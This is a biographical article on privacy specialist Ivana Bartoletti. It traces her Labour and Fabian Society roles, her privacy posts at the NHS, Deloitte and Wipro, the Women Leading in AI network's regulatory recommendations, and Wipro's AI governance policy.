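# Ivana Bartoletti: a career from privacy practice to chief privacy and AI governance officer at Wipro

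## Education, Labour politics and first privacy posts, to 2018

Ivana Bartoletti is an Italian-born privacy specialist who built her career in London. She is vice president and global chief privacy and AI governance officer at Wipro, an Indian technology services company. AI Magazine's *The AI Interview* (2026) traces her route into the field to an interest in who holds power, how they use it and whose interests it serves. Before 2018 she held a series of privacy jobs and was also active in the British Labour Party, and her party activity is much better documented than her jobs.

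### Privacy work and the GDPR

Data protection is the law and practice governing how organisations collect, use and share information about people. A privacy professional puts it into effect inside an organisation. For example, if a bank wants to use its customers' payment records to decide who to offer a loan, the privacy professional must find out which records the bank holds, whether the law allows it to reuse them for this purpose, who else will see them, how long the bank will keep them and what it should tell the customers. Privacy professionals usually also handle requests from people who want a copy of their file, and deal with the regulator when data leaks. A chief privacy officer is the executive responsible for this work across a whole company.

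The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, has applied since 25 May 2018. It kept most of the principles of a 1995 directive but replaced the separate national laws that implemented them with one directly binding text. In Britain, the maximum fine rose from £500,000 to €20 million or four per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for the most serious violations. Organisations must now be able to demonstrate that they comply, tell the regulator within 72 hours about a data breach that puts people at risk, and assess high-risk projects before starting them. Public bodies and companies whose main business involves monitoring people on a large scale must appoint a data protection officer. The GDPR also turned privacy by design from a recommendation into a legal duty, requiring organisations to build data protection into a system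 from the start.

Small organisations also had to comply with GDPR. The Fabian Society, a left-wing think tank and membership society founded in 1884 and affiliated to the Labour Party, had about 7,300 members in June 2018. According to its *Annual Report 2017-18* (2018), it spent part of that year on GDPR compliance and on a new database, website and privacy policy, which its general secretary, Andrew Harrop, said took "a vast quantity of work behind the scenes". Bartoletti was the Society's vice-chair at the time, but the annual report does not link her to this work.

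Privacy work is closely related to AI governance, meaning the rules, roles and checks by which an organisation or a state controls how people build and use AI. Machine-learning systems learn from large amounts of data, much of it about people, so developers face the question of whether they can lawfully reuse that data before they train a model. The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect someone, such as a refusal of credit. A privacy team that already keeps a data inventory and reviews risky projects therefore has much of what it needs to review AI systems.

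A recruitment model can use lawful data and still reject more women than men with the same qualifications. That would be algorithmic discrimination, which is unfair treatment of people in a protected group that results from an automated system. Addressing it requires equality law and statistics as well as privacy law.

### Italy, two degrees and an unnamed minister

While campaigning in London in the spring of 2016, Bartoletti told the Italian news site Eunews that she had already been in politics in Italy, where she came from the PDS and had worked with Piero Fassino and Massimo D'Alema. The PDS, or Democratic Party of the Left, succeeded the Italian Communist Party in 1991. D'Alema led it in the mid-1990s and was prime minister from 1998 to 2000; Fassino later led its successor party. The interview does not give her role or the years. She moved to London some time before 2011, when her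 name starts to appear in Labour circles there.

The only sources for Bartoletti's education are biographies. A speaker biography at KuppingerCole, an analyst firm that runs technology conferences, lists a Master of Laws degree with distinction and a postgraduate management degree in European public affairs. AI Magazine describes her background as law and political science. The two accounts are broadly consistent, but no known public source names a university or a year. Eunews reports that she finished a second degree, possibly one of the two postgraduate degrees, before she found a job in the National Health Service (NHS).

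The Portobello Bookshop's author page, *Ivana Bartoletti*, describes her as a former "adviser to the Minister of Human Rights" but does not give the minister's name, the country or a date. This biography is the only source for the claim. Her earlier life in Italian politics suggests an Italian minister, but Italian cabinets have not usually had a minister with that title, so the phrase may be a loose translation. No evidence identifies the minister as D'Alema or Fassino. Both held government office, but neither was a minister of human rights, and she did not tell Eunews that she had worked for either man in a ministry.

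### The NHS, Barclays and Sky

Bartoletti's first known privacy post was in the NHS. Eunews describes it as a manager's job dealing with legal files on privacy and sensitive data. The Portobello Bookshop gives her title as information governance manager and her employer as NHS Counter Fraud and Security Management, which handled fraud against the health service and the security of its staff and premises. Both accounts probably come from Bartoletti herself, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

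Information governance is the health service's name for its rules on confidentiality, records and data security. Applying these rules is awkward in a counter-fraud body because investigators may want records that were collected for other purposes. To check whether a claim is genuine, for example, an investigator may want information that a patient gave to get treatment and details that a nurse gave the payroll office to get paid. Someone has to work out when the law permits this and how much of each file the investigator needs to see.

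KuppingerCole also lists "senior roles" at the bank Barclays and the broadcaster Sky, which, like the NHS, hold records on millions of people. The Org's *Ivana Bartoletti*, an undated entry in an online company directory and not a strong source, gives her title at Sky as data protection manager. No job title is available for Barclays. None of the three posts has a public start or end date. KuppingerCole lists them in the order NHS, Barclays, Sky, which may be chronological. All three came before she moved to the consultancy Gemserv, where she was head of privacy by 2018.

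### The Fabian Women's Network

In autumn 2011 the Fabian Women's Network launched a magazine, *Fabiana*, with Bartoletti as editor. Seema Malhotra, later a Labour MP, had founded the network, a section of the Fabian Society, in 2005 to bring more women into public life. In the first issue's editorial, *A New Generation, a New Agenda*, Malhotra (2011) thanked Bartoletti for getting the magazine started and pointed out that women held just 22 per cent of seats in the House of Commons.

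The network also set up a political education and mentoring scheme that year. Bartoletti won a place in the first intake "against stiff competition", the Hackney Gazette reported. Harriet Harman, then Labour's deputy leader, was to be her mentor.

Bartoletti was certainly a leading figure in the Fabian Women's Network from 2011, but she may not have become its chair until later. The network's website lists Malhotra as chair from 2005 to 2011 and Bartoletti from 2011 to 2018 (Fabian Women's Network, 2020). Yet in autumn 2011 Malhotra was still signing herself director, and Bartoletti appeared further down the committee list as editor. In April 2013, *Labour's MEP lists. I'm angry and disappointed* (Worth, 2013) listed Bartoletti as deputy director. Jon Worth, who blogs on European politics, compiled his list from what he could find online and invited corrections, so he may have copied an old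 biography. The website's account is also uncertain because it looks back over many years. It dates the first formally elected committee to 2013, with Bartoletti as a member, and may have applied a later title to her role in 2011.

The end of her term as the network's chair is clear, because the Fabian Society lists her as chair for 2017-18 and Sara Hyde for the year after.

Her last report as chair, printed in the Society's 2017-18 report, describes the network's work. The network was collecting good practice on keeping women safe in the Labour movement, after #MeToo and its party counterpart #LabourToo, and preparing guidance for councils on homeless women. It ran a public speaking club, and in May 2018 it held the launch of Women Leading in AI, a campaign for AI regulation and for women to help shape it. The mentoring scheme had reached its seventh intake, and 43 women who had gone through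 it had won council seats. That is an impressive number, though women who apply for political mentoring are presumably more likely than most to stand for office anyway.

### Two candidacies

Bartoletti stood for election twice and lost both times, according to her entry in Who Can I Vote For?, an online database of candidates.

Bartoletti first sought election in 2014, to the European Parliament. Worth's list from the year before has eight Labour candidates for London's eight seats, two of them already members of the Parliament. Voters chose a party, and its seats went to candidates from the top of its list downwards. A newcomer's chances therefore depended mainly on the earlier ballot in which party members ranked the candidates. Worth was furious about how Labour had drawn up its shortlists and suspected that selectors had removed strong candidates to clear the way for others, but he passed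 no judgement on Bartoletti. Labour won four seats in London, and she did not get one.

Two years later she came much closer to winning, as Labour's candidate for Havering and Redbridge in the London Assembly, the elected body that scrutinises the capital's mayor. The Conservatives held the seat, which is on the city's north-eastern edge. A Eunews reporter who followed her around Ilford described most of the constituency as a heartland of conservatism and hostility to the European Union. The vote was seven weeks before the Brexit referendum, an awkward time for an Italian to canvass there. She told Eunews that she would never tell a voter the EU was beautiful as it was, only that it could become so.

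Her campaign was about the cost of living in London. With Sadiq Khan, Labour's candidate for mayor, she promised to freeze public transport fares, which she said had risen by 42 per cent under Boris Johnson. She also backed Khan's plan for a body that would combine public and private money to build homes, and complained that insurers were buying up new blocks of flats and trading them in Singapore. Privacy comes up in the interview only as her day job.

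London Elects' *Declaration of Results of Poll* (2016) shows that Keith Prince, the Conservative, won the 5 May vote with 64,483 votes to Bartoletti's 63,045, with the UK Independence Party third on 26,788. The margin was 1,438 votes out of about 171,000, or 0.8 of a percentage point. Officials rejected 1,768 ballot papers, more than the margin, but 1,451 of those were blank, leaving little to dispute. The Ilford Recorder noted that the result went against the trend elsewhere in London, where Khan was on course to become mayor.

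### Chair of the Fabian Society

Meanwhile, Bartoletti was rising within the Society. All its members vote every two years for the executive committee that leads it. Harrop (2017), in *Executive Committee 2017-19*, announced her election and listed her, along with Khan, as a member of the outgoing 2015-2017 committee. She was vice-chair in 2017-18 under Kate Green, a Labour MP, and then succeeded Green as chair.

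No single record gives the dates of Bartoletti's chairmanship. In the author's note to an article on the Society's website, Green gives her own term as 2016 to 2018. The Fabian Society's *Annual Report 2018-19* (2019) lists Bartoletti as chair, and in it Harrop thanks both women as chairs of the 2017-2019 committee, so the handover came partway through that committee's term. The Society holds its annual general meeting in November, so November 2018 is a fair guess for the handover.

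She was still chair in the Fabian Society's *Annual Report 2019/2020* (2020), published on 11 November. Her contribution mentions the row over A-level results in August 2020 and the reopening of schools, so she wrote it in late summer at the earliest. The *Annual Report 2020/2021* (2021) lists Martin Edobor, previously her vice-chair, as chair and Bartoletti as an ordinary member of the executive. She therefore held the post for about two years, from 2018 to late 2020.

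The post gave her more access than direct power over policy, because the Society takes no collective positions and everyone who writes for it does so in their own name. Keir Starmer sat on her executive until April 2020, when he became Labour leader. Membership rose from 7,247 in June 2019 to 7,925 a year later. Harrop attributed the growth to a revival of Fabian politics in the party after its defeat in the December 2019 general election. The Society also ran a deficit and cut staff in the same period. In her 2020 report, Bartoletti called the cuts a difficult decision and blamed fundraising lost because of the election.

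Her writing as chair reflected her profession. In the 2018-19 report, she called herself a data specialist and wrote about the Commission on Workers and Technology, a two-year inquiry into automation that the Society ran with the trade union Community. She also contributed to the commission's online debates. By autumn 2020, with much of the country working from home, she was telling members that privacy and data had become "mainstream topics of conversation".

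## Consultancy work, Women Leading in AI and a first book, 2018 to 2021

Between 2018 and 2021 Bartoletti worked for two consultancies, Gemserv and Deloitte, advising organisations on privacy. She also co-founded a campaign for AI regulation, wrote a book on the politics of AI and co-edited another on its use in finance. Public sources document the campaign much more fully than her consultancy work.

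### Gemserv and Deloitte

KuppingerCole lists Bartoletti as head of privacy and data protection at Gemserv in 2018. Gemserv began in 2002 as the administrator of rules for the British electricity market. It later did similar work for smart meters and sold advice on cyber security and data protection to clients in other industries. Data protection advice was in demand in 2018 because the GDPR was new and many organisations had no privacy staff of their own.

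Deloitte, one of the "Big Four" accounting firms, is a far larger business that sells audits, tax advice, consulting and risk management. Bartoletti was there by 2021, when the Chartered Governance Institute listed her as a conference speaker with the title of technical director for privacy. She had probably joined earlier. Deloitte's profile of her mentions a 2019 award but neither of the books she published in 2020, which suggests that the firm wrote it before they came out.

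According to that profile, she worked on privacy by design for AI and blockchain projects. Starting early matters with AI because some choices are expensive to reverse. An insurer planning a pricing model can decide which customer details the model needs, how long to keep the training data and what staff will tell a customer whose premium has gone up. If the insurer discovers after training that it had no right to use some of the records, deleting them from the database does not remove their influence on the model, and the insurer may have to retrain it.

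Blockchain conflicts with data protection law more directly. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers hold in identical copies, and it is useful because old entries are hard to change. Yet under the GDPR people can demand that an organisation correct wrong data about them and, in some circumstances, erase it. Organisations commonly get round this by keeping the personal data in an ordinary database and putting only a code computed from it on the ledger. They can then delete the original, although the code may still count as personal data as long as someone could match it to a person.

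While she was at Deloitte, the conference organiser GRC World Forums published a biography that lists her subjects as privacy by design and the ethical problems of AI and "big data", but not blockchain. None of these biographies names a client or a project, so there is no way to judge how the work turned out.

She sometimes appeared in public in roles other than consultant. The programme for Cooley's *AI Conference* (2018), which the law firm held that October, lists her on a panel about who is liable when AI goes wrong. It describes her as chair of the Fabian Women's Network and does not mention Gemserv.

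### How Women Leading in AI began

Women Leading in AI started with a conference at the London School of Economics on 22 May 2018. Allison Gardner, who taught bioinformatics at Keele University and was a councillor in Newcastle-under-Lyme, organised it, and Bartoletti chaired it. Alexsis Wintour, a business executive who attended, described the conference in Digital Jersey's *Meet the female leaders and influencers of Artificial Intelligence* (2018).

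Besides biased data, the speakers discussed topics such as employment and the legal status of AI. Catherine Colebrook, chief economist at the think tank IPPR, pointed to research suggesting that women are less likely than men to look for a different kind of job. Wintour concluded that automation could leave many women behind, since they hold a large share of low-skilled jobs. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist at the University of Bath, argued against making AI systems legal persons. She pointed out that the law deters people with punishments they fear, such as solitary confinement, which a machine does not care about. If she is right, the people who build and use a system have to answer for the harm it does. The network's later proposals all placed the duties on those people.

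Another example from the day was Enron, the American energy company, which had an excellent code of ethics and ignored it while overstating its earnings by several hundred million dollars. Technology companies were publishing AI principles at the time, and the example shows why a campaigner might prefer a law to such principles.

Bartoletti co-founded the network, although HuffPost UK and the conference organisers GRC World Forums and RegHorizon call her its founder. A 2020 interview with Gardner, Response-ability.tech's *Dr Allison Gardiner* (the title misspells her name), names three co-founders: Gardner, Bartoletti and Reema Patel, who worked at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body concerned with data and AI in society. Deloitte, The Portobello Bookshop and press coverage from 2019 also describe Bartoletti as a co-founder, and Keele University described Gardner as one in August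 2019.

Gardner told Response-ability.tech that she had met Bartoletti and Patel through the Fabian Society. Researchers such as Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru were showing at the time how biased AI systems could be, and Gardner blamed many of the failures on development teams with too few women and too little ethnic diversity. People in policy circles who talked about AI without understanding it also annoyed her, though she did not count Bartoletti or Patel among them. By Gardner's account, Bartoletti prompted them to act by saying, "Right, let's do something about it!" They decided to hold a conference with only women speakers, and it attracted more interest than they had expected.

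All three founders came from a society affiliated to the Labour Party, but Gardner insisted that the network was not party political. She and Patel were councillors, and she credited their Westminster links with giving the network access to the Commons committee on digital policy and a cross-party parliamentary group on AI.

### Ten recommendations for regulating AI

The network launched its report, with ten recommendations to the British government, at an event in Parliament in 2019. Deloitte and RegHorizon both date the report to 2018, perhaps confusing it with the conference. Best Practice AI, an advisory firm whose staff attended the launch, printed all ten in *Women Leading in AI puts forth 10 principles for responsible AI*. Each recommendation is only a sentence or two long, and several leave the hardest choices open.

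The first was to regulate the deployment of AI the way governments regulate medicines. A drug company has to test a product in stages and show the regulator that it is safe and works. The regulator then licenses it for particular conditions, keeps collecting reports of side effects and can withdraw it. On that model, the developer of a recruitment system would test it on different groups of applicants, submit the results and wait for permission before selling it for that purpose.

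The comparison with medicines works best for how a system is used. Gardner told Response-ability.tech about an American hospital's system for allocating beds. Its developers had tried hard to avoid bias, but it discriminated against Black and Asian patients once it was running. The hospital was monitoring the results, found the fault fairly quickly and corrected it. A licence tied to one setting, with checks afterwards, is designed to catch that kind of failure. The comparison is weaker for updates, because a pill's chemistry stays the same while a developer may change software every week. The regulator would have to decide which updates need a new licence.

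The second recommendation was for an AI regulator to work alongside the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, then the government's advisory body. The regulator would audit algorithms, investigate complaints from individuals, and issue notices and fines for breaches of the GDPR and equality and human rights law. The Information Commissioner could already issue fines under the GDPR. Fines for discrimination would have been a bigger change, because Britain's equality regulator can investigate and go to court but has no general power to fine.

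Gardner cited New York City as an example of what happens without such powers. She said the legislature reduced an ambitious bill on algorithmic assessment to one that only created a body to review algorithms and make recommendations. Whenever that body asked for something to examine, she said, it was told the material was intellectual property, and after a year its members considered the exercise a waste of time.

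According to Best Practice AI, Sue Daley of techUK, the technology industry's trade association, used the launch to urge the network to consider building the regulator out of an existing institution. This would avoid needless complexity and duplicated work. Her members would be the ones regulated, but the point has merit. A bank that used AI to approve loans would already answer to the financial regulator, the Information Commissioner and the courts. Daley and the network may also not have disagreed much, because the recommendation was for a regulatory "function", which an existing body could have housed.

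Under two further, linked recommendations, companies could earn a "Certificate of Fairness" for an AI system and display a mark like the kitemark on British consumer goods, and certificate holders would face reduced liability. It is unclear from the wording whether that means lower fines, lower damages or both. Each industry would define its own criteria, roughly as with food labelling.

The difficulty is that definitions of fairness can conflict. Suppose that 80 of every 100 older applicants for a loan would repay it, and 60 of every 100 younger ones. A bank using a perfectly accurate model would approve 80 of the first group and 60 of the second. It would make no mistakes, but the two groups would have unequal chances of a loan. To equalise the rates, the bank would have to refuse some older people who would repay or lend to some younger people who would not. Under this scheme, the industry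 would choose which kind of fairness the certificate measures, even though the certificate reduces the industry's own liability. Roger Taylor of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation touched on this problem at the launch when he said that the power to define fairness is unevenly shared among the people affected.

The network also called for mandatory algorithm impact assessments wherever an AI system has a significant effect on individuals. A privacy team can complete the assessment the GDPR requires without measuring whether the system works equally well for women and men. An algorithm assessment would make that measurement routine. Gardner was helping to write a technical standard on algorithmic bias for the engineers' association IEEE. The standard included an assessment with a "go/no-go" point, where the developers may have to conclude that they cannot release the system. Without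 such a point, an assessment can easily become paperwork for a decision managers have already made.

Public bodies had an extra duty. A council that used software to decide who gets help with housing would have to tell applicants so, explain how the software reached its decision and say what would need to change for a different result. A refusal might then read, "You would have qualified if your savings had been £2,000 lower." The applicant can check this against their actual savings and appeal if the council has the amount wrong. The council can give this explanation without understanding every internal step of the model, because staff can alter the inputs one at a time and see when the answer changes.

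The remaining recommendations concerned work. Companies would publish the effect of AI on their workforce and offer retraining to employees whose jobs they were automating. They would have to pay into a digital skills fund for any of those employees they could not redeploy. That puts part of the cost of automation on the business that gains from it, but the recommendation sets no rate, and it would be hard to prove that AI caused a redundancy when a company was also losing customers or moving offices. The list ended with a national skills audit and a training programme, with particular efforts to bring young women into technology.

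Some of this went further than the House of Lords committee on AI, which had concluded in April 2018 that blanket regulation specific to AI would be inappropriate at that stage. Lord Clement-Jones, the Liberal Democrat who had chaired the committee, argued at the launch that regulation could create commercial opportunities. Jo Stevens, a Labour MP on the Commons digital committee, said that time had run out for big technology companies to regulate themselves.

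### Which ideas became law

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains versions of several of these ideas. No known source credits the network with any of them, and many other people were proposing similar measures at the time.

Under the Act, developers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applications or score people for credit, must assess them against set requirements and attach the CE mark, also used on toys and electrical goods, before putting them on the market. Developers carry out the assessment themselves for most of these systems, which makes the process much closer to product safety law than to the licensing of medicines. National authorities can demand documents and impose fines. Public bodies and some private companies must assess how a high-risk system affects fundamental rights before they use it. Organisations must also tell people when they use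 such systems to make or support decisions about them. People have a right to an explanation of certain decisions, but the Act doesn't require anyone to tell them what would have changed the outcome.

Britain took a different approach in the government's 2023 white paper, which set out five principles. techUK lists them as safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and the ability to contest a decision (some of the names are longer in the original). The approach was "context-specific", meaning that existing regulators would apply the principles in their own fields. The government therefore agreed with Daley on the question of a new regulator.

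British law contains part of the network's recommendation on automated decisions. The Data Protection Act 2018, in force before the network published its report, required written notice of some decisions made entirely by machine. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 requires organisations to give people information about significant decisions made this way and a means to contest them, though it also gives organisations more freedom to automate such decisions. The network's proposal was stronger because it required an explanation.

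Neither the EU Act nor British law includes the certificate with reduced liability or the payment for workers whom AI displaces. Large British employers have paid an apprenticeship levy since 2017, but the amount depends on their pay bill, not on how many jobs they automate.

### The network after the report

According to RegHorizon's biography of Bartoletti, technology leaders, international institutions and the media backed many of the report's recommendations, but the biography does not name any of them. There is independent evidence that the report attracted some attention, though coverage is much weaker support than endorsement. Best Practice AI described a packed room, 7wData's *Women Leading In AI (WLinAI) Demand Tough Controls On Discriminatory Algorithms* (2019) preserves press coverage of the report, and Villegas gave it a short notice in *Women Confront AI Discrimination*.

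The network continued to hold free conferences, usually once a year. Gardner told Response-ability.tech that free tickets kept the event open to people who could not pay, but also meant a great deal of unpaid work. She thought it was in some ways unethical to ask speakers to speak without pay.

In 2022 Bartoletti represented the network abroad at the United Nations' Internet Governance Forum, where she gave a short talk with Emma Gibson of the women's rights organisation Equality Now, a partner in the digital rights coalition AUDRi. The summary of *A global framework to AI transparency* (Internet Governance Forum, 2022) warns that opaque automated decisions could entrench poverty and discrimination, with particular harm to women of colour, and lists Bartoletti as the network's founder and chair. Gardner, who also served as a director of the network, became Labour MP for Stoke-on-Trent South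 in 2024 and now co-chairs the cross-party parliamentary group on AI.

### Two books and an award

Bartoletti's first book of her own, *An Artificial Revolution: On Power, Politics and AI*, came out in 2020 with the Indigo Press, a small London publisher. It mainly argues that AI is a political matter before it is a technical one. People decide what data to collect, how to label it and what to leave out, so data does not simply describe the world, and much of it records earlier discrimination. A system that learns from such data can repeat that discrimination against women, ethnic minorities and the poor while looking impartial. The book also draws attention to the low-paid workers who label training data for AI systems and are usually left out of discussions of automation.

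She then turns to democracy, connecting AI with the rise of populism and warning that societies are letting a few companies and governments shape the technology with little public debate. She calls for legal scrutiny, international oversight and political change, because she thinks a company cannot use technical fixes to remove an injustice that its data accurately reflects. According to Best Practice AI, she had similarly linked responsible AI to existing inequalities, and to the question of what a fairer world would look like, when she opened the launch in Parliament. In coverage republished by 7wData, she had also complained that so many virtual assistants have a subservient female character, and said that AI should not be "a puppet for men's assumptions and desires".

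The argument is strongest where a model is accurate about an unjust situation. If women have had fewer promotions because managers passed them over, a model that predicts few promotions for women is correct, and better engineering cannot settle whether the employer should act on the prediction. The argument is less convincing for ordinary faults. The American hospital in Gardner's example fixed its system because it was checking the results, and did not have to wait for wider political change.

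*The AI Book*, also from 2020, is a handbook on AI in financial services for investors and entrepreneurs, with short chapters by many contributors. It came from Fintech Circle, a London network for people in financial technology, and Bartoletti was one of several editors. Editing it brought her closer to the companies that her own book criticises, as is normal for a privacy consultant, whose clients are mostly the organisations that hold the data.

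The award that Deloitte mentions is Woman of the Year at the 2019 Cyber Security Awards, an annual British industry competition run by an organiser of the same name. A conference biography still mentioned the award in 2022, after she had left Deloitte for Wipro.

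## Wipro since 2021: from data privacy to AI governance

Bartoletti left Deloitte for Wipro in 2021. Her first known title there covered only data privacy, but by the end of September 2024 it also included AI governance. Wipro has published its AI policy online, so the procedures behind this job are easier to examine than those behind her earlier ones.

### A company that uses AI and sells it

Wipro, based in Bengaluru, builds and runs computer systems for other organisations. *Empowering enterprises to lead in an AI-first world*, the website for its latest annual report, divides the business into consulting, technology services, engineering and business process services (doing clients' routine office work). Wipro's clients include banks, insurers, health companies and manufacturers.

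Wipro would need a privacy chief even if it did no work with AI, because most of its employees are in India and most of its customers are elsewhere. In its sustainability figures for the year to March 2026, Wipro reports 236,322 employees, including 8,175 at its consultancy Capco. Excluding Capco, 83 per cent of them work in India. The Americas bring in about 62 per cent of Wipro's IT services revenue and Europe 27 per cent, according to the annual report it files in the United States. An engineer in India may therefore need to see a German bank's customer records, which the GDPR generally allows only with safeguards, such as a contract binding the recipient to European standards.

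Wipro uses AI heavily. In a promotional customer story, Microsoft says that Wipro uses AI in recruitment, that recruiters' workload has fallen by 30 per cent, and that an AI assistant has replaced the company's old helpdesk systems. Wipro also builds AI for others. Gandharv (2026), in *Wipro CEO*, describes a contract to run the technology of a chain of animal hospitals, with AI that predicts faults, and another to automate a European chemicals company's software operations. In August, Rediff's *Wipro To Train 10,000 AI Specialists With Google Cloud* (2026) reported that Wipro plans to have 10,000 certified specialists working on products based on Google's Gemini models.

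Wipro's annual report for the year to March 2026 lists AI among its main business risks. *Wipro Flags Rising AI Risks, Warns Of Legal & Financial Impact*, published by Free Press Journal in June, summarises how flawed algorithms, bias and uncertain regulation could all lose the company money and damage its reputation. Clients may also demand warranties, indemnities and the right to audit its AI. In its American filing, Wipro adds that it could have to pay damages for "wrong decisions or actions taken due to AI solutions implemented by us". Companies list almost every conceivable risk in these reports, so the disclosure doesn't mean that such a claim has occurred. It does explain the commercial case for Bartoletti's post, because someone at Wipro has to have kept the records if a client wants to audit an AI system.

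### How AI governance entered her title

A 2022 conference biography called Bartoletti global data privacy officer, as did Virginia Tech's *Pamplin College of Business names Ivana Bartoletti* in January 2023. That November, Arora (2023) called her global privacy officer in *Wipro Chief Hails India's Key Role in AI Ethics*. A day later, CIOTechOutlook's *India's Role Key in Shaping AI Rules Says Ivana Bartoletti* (2023) gave her title as "global chief privacy officer". Journalists often shorten titles, so the last two probably refer to the same post.

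Bartoletti's title includes AI governance in Samaan's December 2024 UN News interview, *AI literacy is 'crucial' for individuals and more regulation is needed*. According to the version history of Wipro's AI policy, *Responsible Use and Development of AI*, the general counsel and the chief risk officer approved the first version in June 2023. The "Chief Privacy and AI Governance Officer" approved the second on 30 September 2024 and the third on 7 April 2026. Wipro therefore most likely added AI governance to her title between late November 2023 and September 2024.

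No known announcement from Wipro explains the change. The history does show that approval of the AI policy passed from the company's top lawyer and its risk chief to her office, so the new title came with at least one new power. (The policy gives only the job title, but nobody else is known to have held it.)

The title "vice president" first appears in a November 2025 speaker biography for DataFest, a conference in Georgia. She may have had that rank earlier, since newspapers tend to leave it out. The latest dated source that places her in the post is the AI Magazine interview of May 2026. As of early December 2026, no known source reports that she has left or names a successor.

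### Three parts of the job

Bartoletti told AI Magazine that her role has three parts. The first is internal work with engineers, lawyers, product staff and client teams to put principles on privacy and AI into practice. Her remit includes Wipro's own systems and its work for clients.

The second part is to represent Wipro at international forums, contribute to regulatory consultations, and talk to policymakers and standards bodies about how EU, US and UK rules will work in practice. The third is to watch for risks that the law does not yet cover. She gave AI Magazine two examples, emotional AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out a series of steps on their own), and said she expected answers to some of the open governance questions within 18 months.

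This describes her responsibilities but gives no example of a project that she changed or stopped. *Wipro's Ivana Bartoletti on AI Governance and Privacy*, an undated interview in AI Magazine, is even vaguer about her team, which she describes as "embedding ethical principles into the heart of technology". The interview is more specific about synthetic data, which are artificial records that imitate the patterns in real ones. She recommends them because developers can test a model without exposing anyone's file, though she accepts that poor synthetic data may be inaccurate or still make a real person identifiable.

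### The checks an AI project must pass

The AI policy is much more concrete. For example, a Wipro team that wants to build a generative AI tool to rank job applicants for a client needs the client's agreement first. If the contract doesn't mention AI, the default is not to use it. Before development starts, the team must fill in a questionnaire that classifies the tool's risk. For a high-risk system, the AI governance team recommends controls. A Responsible AI Taskforce, whose members come from different departments and keep their usual jobs, also reviews the use case.

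Applications contain personal data, so the team must also complete a data protection impact assessment with the privacy department while designing the tool. It then has to test the results for bias across demographic groups and give them to the taskforce. The team must fix any "material" bias before the tool goes live. The tool is audited before launch and at regular intervals afterwards. Recruitment is also a restricted use, like credit decisions and medical decision support, so an authorised person must sign off before anyone relies on the output.

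Wipro bans a few uses of AI, including deepfakes that misrepresent real people and automated scoring of individuals by race, gender, religion or disability. Staff can report problems to Bartoletti's office, among others, and the policy forbids retaliation against anyone who reports a concern in good faith.

Wipro's earlier *Responsible Use and Development of Generative AI* covered only generative AI and had neither the bias test nor the list of banned uses, but it required a steering committee to approve every use case. The current rules concentrate formal sign-off on the riskier systems. This is sensible for a company with thousands of AI projects, but it relies heavily on people answering the questionnaire honestly. The compulsory bias test is close to the algorithm impact assessment that Women Leading in AI recommended in 2019.

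The policy's main weakness is the word "material". It sets no threshold, so it is unclear whether a tool that shortlists 30 per cent of men and 27 per cent of women would pass. It is also hard to know how well any of this works, because Wipro has published no count of the projects it has reviewed, delayed or refused, and no bias results for the AI it uses in its own recruitment. Its sustainability figures list "AI Governance coverage of tools and apps" as a measure of progress but give no number for it.

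### Who answers for an AI agent

Much of Bartoletti's 2026 interview with AI Magazine is about AI agents, which might, for example, check a supplier's invoice against the order and pay it. If two companies' agents deal with each other and the money goes to the wrong account, investigators may struggle to work out which decision caused the mistake. Bartoletti proposes a principle of "non-delegable responsibility", under which an organisation that deploys an agent could not shift accountability to the agent, to another company in the supply chain or to the user who started it.

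The principle is attractive because it gives the victim someone to hold responsible. Its implications for Wipro are less clear, because Wipro often builds systems that its clients then run. Bartoletti places responsibility on both the organisation that deploys the agent and the one that "put the system into the world", which can be different companies in Wipro's business. The rule protects suppliers like Wipro if only the client is responsible, but if both are, Wipro would have to answer to people it has never dealt with. The limits on damages that Wipro tries to write into its contracts would not normally restrict those people's claims, because they are not parties to the contracts.

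She also argues that nobody can usefully explain each of an agent's many small decisions, so overseers should assess how the system behaves over time. That would help a regulator looking for a pattern of discrimination, but it would be less useful to someone who wants to know why a bank refused them a loan. In her undated interview with AI Magazine, she said that such a person should be told the reasoning, so a bank would need to explain individual decisions as well as assess the system's behavior over time.

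Bartoletti told AI Magazine that most organisations do not know what AI systems they run, who owns them, what data they use or which decisions they influence. She advises them to find out before choosing any controls. She also wants designers to assume that AI agents will fail and to make the damage reversible. She warns against making agents seem human, because employees who trust an agent as they would a knowledgeable colleague may stop using their own judgement.

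### India, AI literacy and jobs

Bartoletti has spoken publicly about India, Wipro's home country, several times since 2023. India passed its Digital Personal Data Protection Act in August 2023, and that November she told Arora that the law was robust and different from the GDPR. One difference is that the Indian law covers only digital data, while the GDPR also applies to organised paper files. She told CIOTechOutlook that India had reason to align with the worldwide discussion of responsible AI because it would be serving global markets. Wipro is an example, with most of its staff in India and most of its revenue from abroad.

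In December 2024, at the Internet Governance Forum in Riyadh, she told Samaan that schools should teach AI literacy. But she called it "totally unfair" to make individuals responsible for their own safety online, because technology companies have far more data and power. She said the duty lies with the companies that release the products and the governments that regulate them.

The following March, she discussed Indian AI with Choudhary and Roychoudhury in *Responsible AI, innovation can go hand-to-hand in India*. They asked whether Indian technology companies should have produced a rival to OpenAI or China's DeepSeek. She thought that government, business and research centres would have to develop an Indian answer together, and that it should deal with problems such as the country's many languages. She accepted that AI would replace some roles but called the overall effect on employment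 "massively overplayed".

Wipro's own figures give her limited support. Free Press Journal's *Wipro AI Initiatives Boost Productivity Equivalent To 20,000 Employees, Says CTO* reports that AI now does work equal to that of 20,000 staff, whom the company has moved to other tasks. Wipro's headcount, excluding Capco, rose from 225,306 in March 2025 to 228,147 a year later. But Wipro bought a business from the electronics company Harman that year, which may account for the rise, and the headcount doesn't show how many people Wipro would have hired without AI. Wipro also warns in its annual report that clients who automate may buy fewer of its traditional services.

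### Campaigning for regulation from inside an AI company

In 2019 Bartoletti's network wanted the state to regulate AI as it regulates medicines, with a regulator that could issue fines. Her more recent remarks are milder. In *AI and trust* (Dixit, 2025), she argued that "AI is already regulated" because existing rules in industries such as finance apply to it too. In an interview for *Technolegal approach of India on AI pragmatic* (Aryan, 2026), she approved of India's soft guidelines because the technology will keep changing every few years.

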